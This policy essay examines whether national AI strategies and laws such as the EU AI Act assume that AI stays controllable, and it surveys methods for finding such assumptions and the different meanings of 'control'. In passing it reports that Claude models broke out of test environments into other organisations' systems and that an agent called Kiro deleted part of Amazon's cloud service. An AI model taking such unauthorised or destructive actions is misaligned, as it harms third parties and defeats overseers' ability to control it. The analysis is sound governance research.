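# Unstated assumptions about AI controllability in national AI strategies

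## What national AI strategies are and what they leave unsaid

National AI strategies set out what governments want from artificial intelligence and how they mean to get it. Like AI laws, they rest on premises that their drafters seldom argue for. Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, rests on one such premise. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants or deciding on loans. If a provider (the party that develops an AI system or places it on the market) has reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, it must act immediately. The European Commission's *Article 20*, the official text as amended up to July 2026, lists what the provider can do: bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it.

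All of these options make sense only if somebody can still stop or correct the system after its release. Article 20 neither states nor argues for this premise, which makes it an unstated assumption.

Leaving a premise unstated can be reasonable. Car recall rules assume that a faulty car will stay where its owner parked it, which is a safe assumption. It is less obvious that an AI system will stay put. A company can cut off a system that runs on its own servers, but it can do much less about a copy that a customer has downloaded. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, also covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system that a provider has to recall may no longer behave as it did when it was sold.

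The same law makes the assumption more bluntly in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The law orders companies to build a button that works and doesn't predict that they will succeed. But it still assumes that companies are able to comply and that there is a safe state for the system to halt in, because the order would be unreasonable otherwise.

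### What a strategy contains

A national AI strategy is a government document devoted to AI that sets goals, funding and principles for the whole country. It is usually not binding law. Many governments call theirs an "action plan" or "policy framework". A general digital strategy with a chapter on AI doesn't count, and neither does an AI plan for a single ministry.

In 2017, Canada published what most researchers regard as the first national AI strategy. The federal government committed $125 million and asked the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research to lead the work, according to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. DataGovHub's *Canada AI Strategy* lists four main goals: more AI researchers and graduates, more collaboration between institutes, a national research community, and "thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications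 of AI. Only the last comes close to the question of whether people can stop an AI system, and in 2017 there was little reason for a plan to attract researchers to address it.

Canada's newest strategy, *AI for All*, is a much bigger document. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched it on 4 June 2026, arguing largely that Canada is among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale and that this gap could drive talent abroad and leave critical parts of the industry under foreign control. The text opens with a message from Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, and draws on more than 11,000 public submissions and a 28-member task force. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) puts the spending at more than C$2 billion. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) sets targets such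 as raising the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Its guiding principle is trust, on the reasoning that people won't use AI, or benefit from it, unless they trust it.

The Canadian government uses the word "control" when it says it wants Canadians to have infrastructure over which they hold "a meaningful degree of sovereign control". This means control by Canada rather than by foreign companies or states. It differs from operational control, which is people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system, because a country could own every chip in its data centres and still be unable to stop the systems running on them.

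In a passage on why AI adoption is slow, the government names low literacy and low trust as the binding constraints and reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. It treats this fear there as an obstacle to adoption and does not ask whether it might be justified. Elsewhere, the government calls the risks of AI real, names deepfakes, bias and the misuse of personal data, and gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute $50 million, partly to track emerging risks. It offers a vision of a Canada "where AI is not a threat". Scholars call such a vision a sociotechnical imaginary when a society shares it, performs it in public and builds institutions around it.

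China and Finland published strategies in the same year as Canada, and many other countries followed. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) counted 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with 30 more in progress. Counts differ somewhat with the definition and the cut-off date. *Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) counted more than 80 by mid-2025. New strategies increasingly come from poorer countries. Emerging economies accounted for more than half of those adopted in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which cautions that such figures show what governments intend, not what they have done.

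Radu also compared 25 of these strategies under eight headings, including workforce, public investment, regulation, the environment, and ethics and responsible AI. None of the eight is about whether people can keep control of AI systems, so that subject would have to fit under ethics or regulation if it came up. Overall, she found that a "pro-innovation paradigm" continues to dominate, which is roughly what one would expect, since governments write these strategies to promote AI.

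### Strategies, laws, codes and accords

A strategy commits a government to very little that a court could enforce. In *AI for All*, the Canadian government promises online safety laws and a new consumer privacy law, but no company has to do anything differently until Parliament passes them.

The AI Act is a binding law with duties, authorities and penalties, but it has been slow to take effect. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the final version appeared in July 2024. In May 2026 the EU's legislators amended it and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products such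 as machinery. Article 20 is among the postponed rules, so the duty to withdraw or disable a faulty system does not bind anyone yet.

A code of practice describes how to comply with a law. The EU published one for general-purpose AI in July 2025, covering transparency, copyright and safety. Signing it is voluntary. The Commission presents it as comparable to a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. But a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming it has obeyed the law. According to the European Parliament briefing, a company that follows the code gets no such presumption.

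Voluntary accords create no legal duties. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have internal controls on what those models can do, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The signatories left open whether to turn the accord into law later, and for now Trump calls it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a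 start", while the White House adviser David Sacks spoke as if the companies had now accepted responsibility and the job was done.

These differences affect how to interpret an omission. If a strategy contains nothing about shutting systems down, the government may have left that to a law. If the law contains nothing either, the decision falls to the companies. But any kind of text can assume that AI systems are controllable. Under the accord, companies should make sure that their models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways. That commitment, like Article 20, is useful only if companies are able to meet it.

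### Three assumptions that lean on each other

A measure like Article 20 rests on three assumptions. The first is that AI stays controllable, so that an off switch works. The second is the gradual-harm assumption, that harms appear slowly, visibly and reversibly enough for rules to be corrected in time. Article 20 works only if someone notices that the system is at fault early enough to limit the damage. The third is that some identifiable person or body is responsible for human oversight, which means monitoring an AI system and being able to step in. For Article 20, a particular company must have the job of acting.

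Suppose a bank uses software to screen loan applications, and after an update the software starts rejecting sound applicants from one part of town. The rejections build up over several weeks until a loan officer whose job includes checking the decisions notices the pattern. The bank tells the provider, the provider switches the software off, and the bank reopens the files. The bank kept control because the harm came slowly enough for the loan officer to act.

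If the software moved money instead of giving advice, a fault could empty a thousand accounts in a minute. The loan officer would still have her job and the off switch would still work, but neither would be any use. If the fault were slow but there were no loan officer, the refusals might go on for years, and their gradual pace would help nobody. The three assumptions therefore depend on one another as safeguards, and a reader who doubts one has some reason to doubt the others.

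Rules also take time to come into force. Seven years will have passed between the Commission's proposal of the AI Act and its full application. The Canadian government recognizes this problem and includes "a commitment to dynamism" in its strategy because change is coming at "staggering speeds". That seems right, but it only works if the government can adapt before serious harm occurs.

### General-purpose models and agents

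All of this was easier to take for granted when most AI did one job. A program that reads X-rays or scores loan applications has a known purpose, a known user and a limited number of ways to go wrong.

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The best-known examples are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then draft a contract, write a computer program or answer a medical question. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by risk, and the Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models later, when they revised the text.

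An AI agent is such a model given a goal and some tools, for instance a web browser, an email account or the ability to run programs. The model picks a step, carries it out, looks at the result and picks the next one, and it can continue without a person approving each step. An agent can therefore do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it.

By December 2026, very capable AI agents are ordinary products. They write and run software, operate other programs and carry out tasks with many steps. The Canadian government plans to give every post-secondary student access to one. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI presented a range of products, including a personal assistant, that Basu describes as an attempt to make AI more persistent and independent in everyday life. Agents can also break into computer systems, even when nobody wants them to.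 Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Mascellino notes that OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The accord's signatories want companies to watch for biological and chemical threats as well.

Rules drafted for narrower systems are hard to apply to general-purpose models and agents. Recalling a model that thousands of products rely on is a far bigger step than withdrawing one piece of loan software, and it is less clear which company should do it. Switching an agent off does not undo what it has already done in someone else's network. The duty in Article 20 applies to systems already on the market or in use, but these incidents began in testing.

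These incidents don't show that people have lost control of AI. The companies themselves disclosed them, so somebody was watching, at least after the fact. But according to a *New York Times* report that Basu cites, OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, the hacking happened even though identifiable people were in a position to act and had time to do so.

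## How to find an assumption that a text does not state

If a critic claims that a law or strategy assumes something, its drafters can reply that they never wrote it. To settle the dispute, an analyst has to distinguish what the text states, what it presupposes, what premises its measures depend on, and what it does not address.

Stated claims are easy to check. For example, the Canadian government's *AI for All* says that Canada is among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale, and anyone with the figures can see whether that is true.

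A presupposition is something that a speaker takes for granted by choosing certain words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the sentence "It's the knave that stole the tarts." Whoever says this accepts that somebody stole the tarts and that the knave did something illegal. Someone who says "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" no longer accuses the knave, but still accepts that somebody stole the tarts. The presupposition is the part that remains when the sentence is denied. Similarly, when a minister promises to "keep" AI under human control, a critic who replies that the government won't keep it under control still accepts that it is under control today.

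A premise that a measure needs in order to work leaves no such trace in the wording. A parliament could pass a grammatical law that orders companies to stop the rain, but the law would be pointless because no company can do that. Article 20 of the EU AI Act orders providers to fix, withdraw or disable a faulty AI system, and it would be just as pointless if providers could do none of these things. To find this premise, an analyst has to ask what the order is meant to achieve.

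A strategy's silence about control is not enough to show that it assumes AI can be controlled. Canada's 2017 plan was meant to attract researchers, so its silence is no reason to conclude that its drafters believed AI would always obey.

### Bacchi's six questions

Carol Bacchi, a political scientist at the University of Adelaide, developed a widely used method for finding what policymakers take for granted. In *Introducing the 'What's the Problem Represented to be?' approach*, Bacchi (2012) recommends starting from a proposed solution and working out what problem it implies. If a government offers women training so that more of them win promotion, it implies, without having to state it, that a lack of training has held them back.

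Canada's strategy illustrates how Bacchi's six questions work. The first is what problem a policy implies. The Canadian government wants to build trust so that more people use AI, which implies that the problem is that people trust AI too little. Bacchi then asks what this view of the problem assumes. One assumption is that AI deserves the trust, since otherwise the government would be persuading people to use something that may hurt them.

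The third question is how the picture came about. In 2017 the Canadian government was worried about a shortage of researchers, so an analyst would want to know when and why it began to treat the public's attitude as the problem. The fourth is what the picture leaves out and whether the problem could be seen differently. For instance, Canadians' fear of AI could be treated as a warning instead of an obstacle. The fifth question is what effects the picture has. If distrust is the problem, money may go to reassurance, and worried citizens may start to seem merely uninformed. Finally, Bacchi asks who spreads and defends the picture and how others could dispute it. Here an analyst would look at the government's task force and at which public submissions made it into the text.

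This reading is a bit unfair to the Canadian government, which also calls the risks of AI real and funds an institute to track them. Bacchi's six questions are better for raising suspicions than for ruling them out. Bacchi does insist that analysts apply all six to their own proposals. This is useful for anyone who complains that a strategy doesn't mention loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems), because that complaint also assumes a view of what the problem is.

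In *Governing AI*, Bacchi recommends the work of Bao-Chau Pham and Sarah Davies, who applied her method to the AI Act in 2024. They began with the Act's risk tiers, which put stricter rules on riskier uses of AI, and worked backwards through EU policy documents from April 2018 to April 2021. They found two problems behind the tiers: Europe needs AI to be productive, and some AI threatens citizens' rights. The responses to these problems conflict, but sorting AI by risk lets the European Commission pursue both.

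Pham and Davies also asked whose rights the Act leaves out, such as those of "people on the move". They were mainly interested in how the Commission presents Europe as an exceptional, more ethical maker of AI. An analyst interested in off switches could have started from the same tiers and reached quite different findings. Pham and Davies acknowledge at the end that their work leaves out industry, the media and national policy.

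In conceptual analysis, the analyst picks an important word in a strategy, lists the properties that the drafters attach to it, and checks whether any of their measures would bring those properties about. In Canada's strategy, "trust" is mostly something that the public lacks. An engineer might care more about whether a system has passed tests that justify trusting it. A government can increase public trust without making systems more trustworthy, so it matters which of the two it funds. The same method applies to India's slogan "AI for All". If a strategy with that slogan funds laboratories but does nothing to make products usable for ordinary people, then "all" refers to people who will receive AI from somebody else and have little part in shaping it.

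### Supposing the premise false

Bacchi describes her method as one that challenges the whole idea of evidence, and she does not aim to sort true assumptions from false ones. Military planners need a stricter method because they have to know which of their assumptions could fail. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), Dewar, Builder and colleagues describe a procedure they developed for the US Army at the research institute RAND. They call an assumption important if its failure would require significant changes to the organisation's plans.

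One of the Army's plans, for example, relied on long-range weapons. The assumption that they would work was important because the plan would be in serious trouble if they didn't. The planners also assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. The Army would do much the same things if it fought alone, so this assumption was unimportant in RAND's sense, even though the Army had spent a lot of effort and money preparing for joint fighting. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind the plan, eight of which the planners had left implicit.

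The same idea can be used to test a clause in a law or strategy. The analyst writes down what the measure is for, then asks whether it would still serve that purpose if the premise were false. If it would, the measure doesn't need the premise. If it wouldn't, the analyst checks the rest of the text for a fallback, which would show that the drafters were not relying on the premise. Dewar and colleagues went through the Army's documents in this way to see where the plan depended on the weapons, and noted that nobody had discussed what to do if the weapons failed. It also helps to state the premise in the weakest form the measure needs, because a stronger version is easier to refute but the measure doesn't depend on it.

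The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities after they happen. If the purpose is to prevent the next incident, this duty may rest on the gradual-harm assumption. We can test this by supposing that the assumption is false, and that the first serious incident strikes everywhere at once and does damage nobody can repair. The report would then come too late to prevent anything. The duty therefore depends on the assumption, but only on a weak version of it, which is that some serious incidents come with enough warning, or on a small enough scale, for people to learn from them. Air accident investigation rests on the same assumption and has worked very well for passengers.

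The answer depends on the measure's purpose, however. If the report is meant to help victims claim compensation, it makes sense no matter how suddenly the harm arrives. An analyst who never states a measure's purpose can get almost any result from this test.

The AI Act has a fallback for fast harm, the "stop" button that Article 14 requires. But the button only helps if somebody is watching and is quick enough to press it, so the fallback for one assumption depends on two others.

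The Act's risk tiers are a rare case where the test can be checked against history. The tiers are meant to put the strictest rules on the most dangerous AI, which works only if someone can tell from a system's intended use how dangerous it will be. If that assumption is false, a model without any particular use would fall between the tiers, and the strict rules might not cover it. General-purpose models are of this kind, and the EU's legislators later gave them their own chapter. The assumption failed for one kind of AI and the law changed, as one would expect from RAND's definition of an important assumption.

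It helps to try the test on a clause where it should find nothing, because a test that found assumptions everywhere would be worthless. The US Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act set up an AI training programme for the officials who buy goods and services for the federal government. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, mention it as an example of slow lawmaking, since it took 445 days from proposal to enactment. If people cannot control advanced AI, officials who buy AI would still benefit from knowing something about it, and probably more so. The same is true if harms come suddenly or if nobody is keeping watch, so the case for the law does not depend on any of the three premises.

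The measure does need other premises, such as that training makes people better at buying. Bacchi would point out that Congress has treated buyers' ignorance as the problem, as in her example about women and promotion. Analysts can therefore use the test only to check whether a measure needs a premise they have named.

Every plan rests on too many assumptions to list usefully, including that the continents will stay roughly where they are, so Dewar and colleagues offer two ways to shorten the list. The first is to look for choices. An army that decides to stress attack over defence must believe something about future wars, but a promise to train excellent soldiers reveals no such belief, because no army plans to train bad ones. By the same reasoning, a promise of "trustworthy AI" is nearly useless to an analyst, while a decision to inspect products only after complaints is very useful. The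 second is to ask whether anything that could plausibly happen within the plan's time frame would make the assumption fail. For a Canadian strategy with adoption targets for 2034, that means considering eight more years of AI progress.

### What counting can add

Reading this closely takes time. Schmid, Pham and Ferl studied 31 documents, and Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 strategies. A language model can process a thousand texts, but less thoroughly.

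Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. In a pilot project, researchers from CSET and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a language model to sort more than 950 of these documents by the risks they cover (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2025). According to CSET, they first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. By April 2026 they had expanded the collection to more than 1,000 documents (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

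The model scored each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 risks. A document gets a 1 if it doesn't mention the risk, a 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and a 3 ("good coverage") if it describes clear measures against the risk, usually in a paragraph or more. In the pilot, the most covered risks were governance failure, security weaknesses in AI systems, and lack of transparency. The least covered were the welfare and rights of AI systems, risks from many AI systems interacting, and the devaluation of human work and culture.

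Hung and colleagues used these scores to study 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Of the 24 risks, the closest to loss of control is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. They found that 38 documents (about 6%) mention this risk and 10 give it good coverage.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 | 73 |
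| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Many AI systems interacting | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

The drafters of the other 646 documents did not necessarily assume that AI will do as people wish. One of the 684 documents, for example, is a law on flood forecasting that mentions AI as a possible research topic for the National Weather Service, and nobody would expect it to discuss AI that disobeys people. Hung and colleagues give a narrow law like this the same weight as a major executive order, and they count proposals along with enacted laws. The 28 documents whose drafters raise the risk but describe no specific measure against it are more interesting. Those drafters evidently knew of the problem, so it makes sense to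 read these documents first and ask why the drafters went no further.

The AGORA documents are mostly American, and most of those are federal. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which did the mapping, warns against treating them as globally representative. It also found that the model tends to record coverage where there is none in documents with a lot of governance language, so the true number of documents about AI pursuing its own goals may be lower than 38.

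The worst error concerns the category "governance failure", which should cover only documents that describe how oversight might fail, not those that merely set up an oversight board. A note to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* concedes that the model did not interpret the category well enough for the category's high ranking to be reliable. Because the category includes rules that fail to keep pace with AI, reliable results would have been the best evidence in the data set on whether lawmakers take the gradual-harm assumption for granted.

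Human readers aren't obviously better than a model at this task. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, applied the same 24 categories to company documents and checked a model against people. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether a passage acknowledges any risk at all, people agreed more with the model (0.64 to 0.88) than with one another (0.43 to 0.72). However, a model and a human can agree and both be wrong, and results from corporate reports may not hold for laws. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is still working on a systematic validation of its own results.

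The choice of documents may matter more than the choice of reader. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored prominent AI policies by the risks they cover, and "alignment and control" scored highest of eight categories. In the federal documents, the nearest equivalent ranks near the bottom. Both results could be right, since people who write prominent AI rules have more reason to think about control than people who write flood laws.

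### Reading too much into a text

Analysts looking for unstated assumptions tend to find the ones they expect. The London think tank Chatham House reviewed national AI strategies, bills and technical literature, held an expert roundtable in March 2022, and identified four common assumptions in AI policy: that AI is intelligent, that better AI requires more data, that states are in a race, and that AI itself can be ethical. Chatham House sensibly accepts that policymakers cannot do without assumptions and that some are useful. For example, assuming that any AI system may be biased keeps people checking for bias.

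The reviewers objected to the first of the four, however, arguing that AI could imitate only narrow facets of human intelligence in certain tasks and might remain ineffective for some uses for many years. This objection looks weak now that general-purpose models write software and carry out long tasks by themselves. The reviewers were right that governments were making an assumption about AI's abilities, but they replaced it with a shaky assumption of their own.

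One remedy is to have two people with opposite views of AI risk run the negation test separately. They should choose the clauses and write down the purposes beforehand, and include some clauses where neither expects to find anything. They will often disagree, given how much people disagree even about whether a passage mentions a risk. But if a sceptic and a worrier both conclude that a clause needs a certain premise, neither is likely to have made it up.

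Arguments from silence are weaker, because people leave things out for many reasons. *Textual silence and the discourse of homelessness* (Huckin, 2002) distinguishes five types of silence, and *Identifying textual silence in scientific research articles* (Dressen, 2002) describes a version of this list with a sixth. Writers may skip what everybody knows, avoid a delicate subject, follow the conventions of a genre, hide something on purpose, leave a gap that they expect readers to understand, or forget. A strategy might not mention loss of control for any of these reasons.

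One way to find out whether an omission is only a convention is to look at what the same people say elsewhere. Geologists, whom Dressen studied, freely tell stories at conferences that they leave out of research articles, such as collecting a rock with an automatic rifle pointed at their back or sleeping badly because of fleas. Similarly, national strategies are promotional documents, and officials who leave a danger out of one may discuss it at length before a parliamentary committee. Dewar and colleagues also advise analysts to consult speeches, testimony and earlier studies, and to talk to the drafters if they can.

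If a strategy is silent on a subject because it falls outside the strategy's remit, some other text should cover it. Hung and colleagues note that AGORA leaves out most general laws, and that banks and hospitals already face heavy regulation that never mentions AI. An analyst should therefore follow the references from a strategy to the laws and agencies it relies on. If one of them is meant to stop a dangerous system, the silence is just a division of labour, but if none is, the case for a real gap is much stronger.

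Omissions made for diplomatic reasons are harder to detect, though drafts can help. If officials deleted a passage on loss of control before publication, they had thought about it. RAND's researchers distinguish assumptions that planners suppress from those they fail to recognise. Their example of a suppressed assumption is that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years, which people in the Army understandably did not want to write down. Interviews can also help to tell the two apart, because a drafter who suppressed an assumption can usually explain what would happen if it failed, while one who never recognised it will probably need time to think.

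Unstated assumptions are hardest to establish when government planning is classified. Hung and colleagues note that some national security documents may be secret and missing from their data. Budgets, testimony and later declassification may eventually reveal a plan for dealing with AI that nobody can stop. Until then, outsiders can show that a published measure depends on a certain premise, but not that the government has no plan in case the premise fails. Showing the dependence is still useful, because companies have to follow the published rules and can't act on a plan they haven't seen.

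## What "controllable" means in policy texts

When officials write about AI, they use "control" to mean at least five things: that operators can stop a system, that it behaves predictably, that companies obey the state, that the country can manage without foreign suppliers, or that society can still change course. A country can have some of these without the others. Anyone who suspects that a law relies on AI staying controllable therefore has to work out which kind of control it relies on.

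### Five senses of control

Operational control is people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. EU legislators want the "stop" button in the AI Act to provide it. Chinese officials have also taken up this sense of control, adding a principle on preventing its loss to their revised AI safety framework. China Daily paraphrases Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, as interpreting the principle to mean keeping AI "firmly under human control". People lose operational control when a system continues after they have told it to stop, or when copies of it run on machines they cannot reach.

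A system is technically reliable if it does what its makers designed it to do and they can predict its behaviour. The first version of the Chinese framework, available in English in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), proposes measures to improve the "safety, fairness, reliability, and robustness" of AI products. A system becomes unreliable when it starts to fail in ways its testers did not foresee. For example, a hospital's X-ray program might begin to misread scans from a new machine, but the hospital keeps operational control because the radiologist can still switch the program off. A program could also behave predictably and be impossible to stop.

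Specialists tend to distinguish reliability from controllability, but a politician who promises "trustworthy AI" could mean either. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memo for US defence and intelligence bodies, treats "reliability" and "governability" as separate principles. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers building reliable systems in one chapter and assessing loss-of-control risk in another.

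State control is a government's power over the companies that make and run AI, the data they hold and the content their systems produce. Chatham House, in a study of why countries want their own AI, describes China's approach as focused partly on "control over data and AI model use". Chinese companies must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they launch a public AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. They had registered 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, according to the newsletter chinapolicy. This criterion for registration suggests that officials worry more about what people read and organise than about whether anyone can switch the software off. Ifri (2022), a French think tank, quotes the Communist Party's journal of record as saying that the Party "cannot maintain its long-term hold on power" if it can't overcome the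 obstacles that the internet presents.

A government loses state control when companies can ignore its regulators, but it may also relax that control on purpose. Singer and Sheehan (2025) explain in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese leaders have wanted both control and growth since 2017, and that the balance shifts with how strong those leaders believe China's technology to be. Few people would think of the ability to shut down an AI system as something to give up in the same way when times are hard.

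Sovereignty means independence from foreign suppliers and their governments. South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025. Its lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, which Chatham House explains as "end-to-end control of the AI system". A country lacks this kind of control if a foreign company can cut off a critical service, or if a foreign government can order the company to do so.

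The last sense is a society's continuing power to decide its own direction. A society loses this power when its voters, courts and officials still make decisions but those decisions no longer change much. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, China's vice-minister of justice, Li Mingzheng, said that AI "cannot deviate from the direction of human civilizational progress" (China Daily, 2025). The remark fits this sense, but it is ambiguous because somebody has to decide which direction counts as progress, and if the Party decides, the remark is also about state control.

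### The history of "secure and controllable"

Chinese officials use the stock phrase *anquan kekong*, usually translated as "secure and controllable". They applied it to computers and networks before they applied it to AI, and originally aimed it at foreign technology.

In written testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Graham Webster described how people in China came to call American technology firms the "eight guardian warriors" because the firms were so deeply embedded in the country's networks. Security-minded analysts and officials spoke of "secure and controllable" systems as the alternative. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance made them more worried. On this view, a router could carry out every command from its Chinese owner and still be uncontrollable, because its American maker might have built in a backdoor.

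American trade officials suspected that China's "secure and controllable" policies were protectionist. According to the *2017 Report to Congress On China's WTO Compliance*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), China promised in 2015 and twice in 2016 that such policies for the commercial sector would not unnecessarily limit foreign sales. USTR concluded that China had continued "myriad mercantilist policies under the guise of cybersecurity", and pointed to falling foreign sales. But USTR was a party to the dispute, and foreign sales can also fall because local products improve. The dispute has lasted, and USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) still has a section on "Secure and Controllable ICT Policies".

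The *Controllability evaluation index for security of information technology products* (2018) is a Chinese national standard for rating how secure and controllable a product is, with separate parts for general-purpose computers and office suites. The government is unlikely to have written it out of concern that office software fails to respond to its users. The official English title changes the meaning slightly by making controllability a means to security, whereas the Chinese title lists "secure" and "controllable" side by side.

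President Xi Jinping has argued that China should adopt foreign technology only if it is "controllable", according to Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021). Industry ministry officials say that foreign network technology tends not to be controllable, so China has to build networks that are "independent and controllable". In this usage, "controllable" refers to sovereignty and has little to do with whether operators can make the equipment do what they want.

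By 2025, officials were using much the same words about AI itself. At the Wuzhen conference they called for AI to develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable direction". Hong used a nearly identical phrase to explain the revised safety framework, but he was talking about runaway AI that could threaten human survival. Officials once used this vocabulary against American routers, and it still carries that older meaning, so a reader can't tell from the phrase alone what an official is worried about.

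Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety, which in English suggests accidents, and security, which suggests enemies. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) traces concern about the "security issues" of AI back to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, where an English writer would have written "safety". Translators tend to choose "secure" in texts about trade and "safe" in texts about AI, so an English reader may not notice that the two sets of texts share a vocabulary.

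The related phrase *zizhu kekong* is even easier to misread. Brookings translates it as "independent and controllable", but the English title of CIIPA's *Autonomous and controllable cybersecurity technology* (2025), a Chinese industry standard for testing software, has "autonomous". Someone who works on AI agents would probably expect the standard to cover software that acts by itself and that people can still stop. If Brookings is right about the phrase, "autonomous" refers to China's independence rather than the software's.

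Even "reliable" can refer to the supplier. Chinese officials test AI chips for a procurement list under the label *anquan kekao*, "secure and reliable". According to World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips*, people often use this term interchangeably with the name of the campaign to replace foreign technology. Chip makers choose whether to submit products, which must pass the tests to get on the list. The tests may well check whether a chip works, but even an American chip that never failed would not suit the campaign's aim, because its supplier is foreign.

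### Losing control without an AI gaining it

Most warnings about loss of control concern an AI system that escapes its operators, but Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They say writers on the subject rarely define control, and propose that it means being able to "set and get goals". The goals have to be plausible, so a lottery winner didn't control the draw. Reaching them also has to take some action, so nobody controls the sunrise.

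On this account, being in control has four requirements, which the paper illustrates with a delivery company. First, the company must be able to set and change its goals, for instance by choosing another means of transport when snow closes a road. Second, it needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is going on, decides what to do, acts, and then checks again. Third, it needs what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, or enough capacity to deal with whatever happens around it. One spare truck is enough for a breakdown but useless after an earthquake. Fourth, the goals of its parts must fit its own. A company whose driver steals the parcels is not in control, even though the driver is.

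Chin and colleagues also define this mathematically, using a function *f(g, s)* that takes a goal *g* and a system *s* for reaching it, and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system is likely to reach it. Somebody is in control of a goal if the function returns "yes" for at least one system available to them. A person can therefore be in control of one goal and not of another, even when the second is a step towards the first. For example, the company may get its parcels delivered without being able to dictate how each driver takes a corner. This is why Chin and colleagues insist on asking who is in control, and at what level.

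AI can undermine any of the four requirements without taking over anything. For example, courts can examine a few pieces of fake evidence, but if people use AI to produce thousands, judges can't check them all. The courts then lose control over whether they find out what happened, even though no AI system has gained control of the courts. In December 2025, an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, causing a regional outage that lasted more than 13 hours. Companies that relied on the service couldn't do what they wanted, although Kiro gained nothing from the outage.

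People can also lose capacity through ordinary use of AI. Chin and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave participants an AI assistant for solving problems, then removed it without warning. On fractions, these participants solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. The effect is large, but it comes from a sudden withdrawal during an experiment. It doesn't show that a whole society would forget how to do fractions, or that forgetting would matter much if calculators stayed available.

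Some people doubt that anyone can control a society. The social theorists Watson and Brezovec argue that outsiders can disturb a political system but not command it. Chin and colleagues reply that these critics' alternative, watching how a system works and shaping its conditions, is very close to indirect control. I find the reply convincing for policy, since governments mostly steer companies through rules and incentives.

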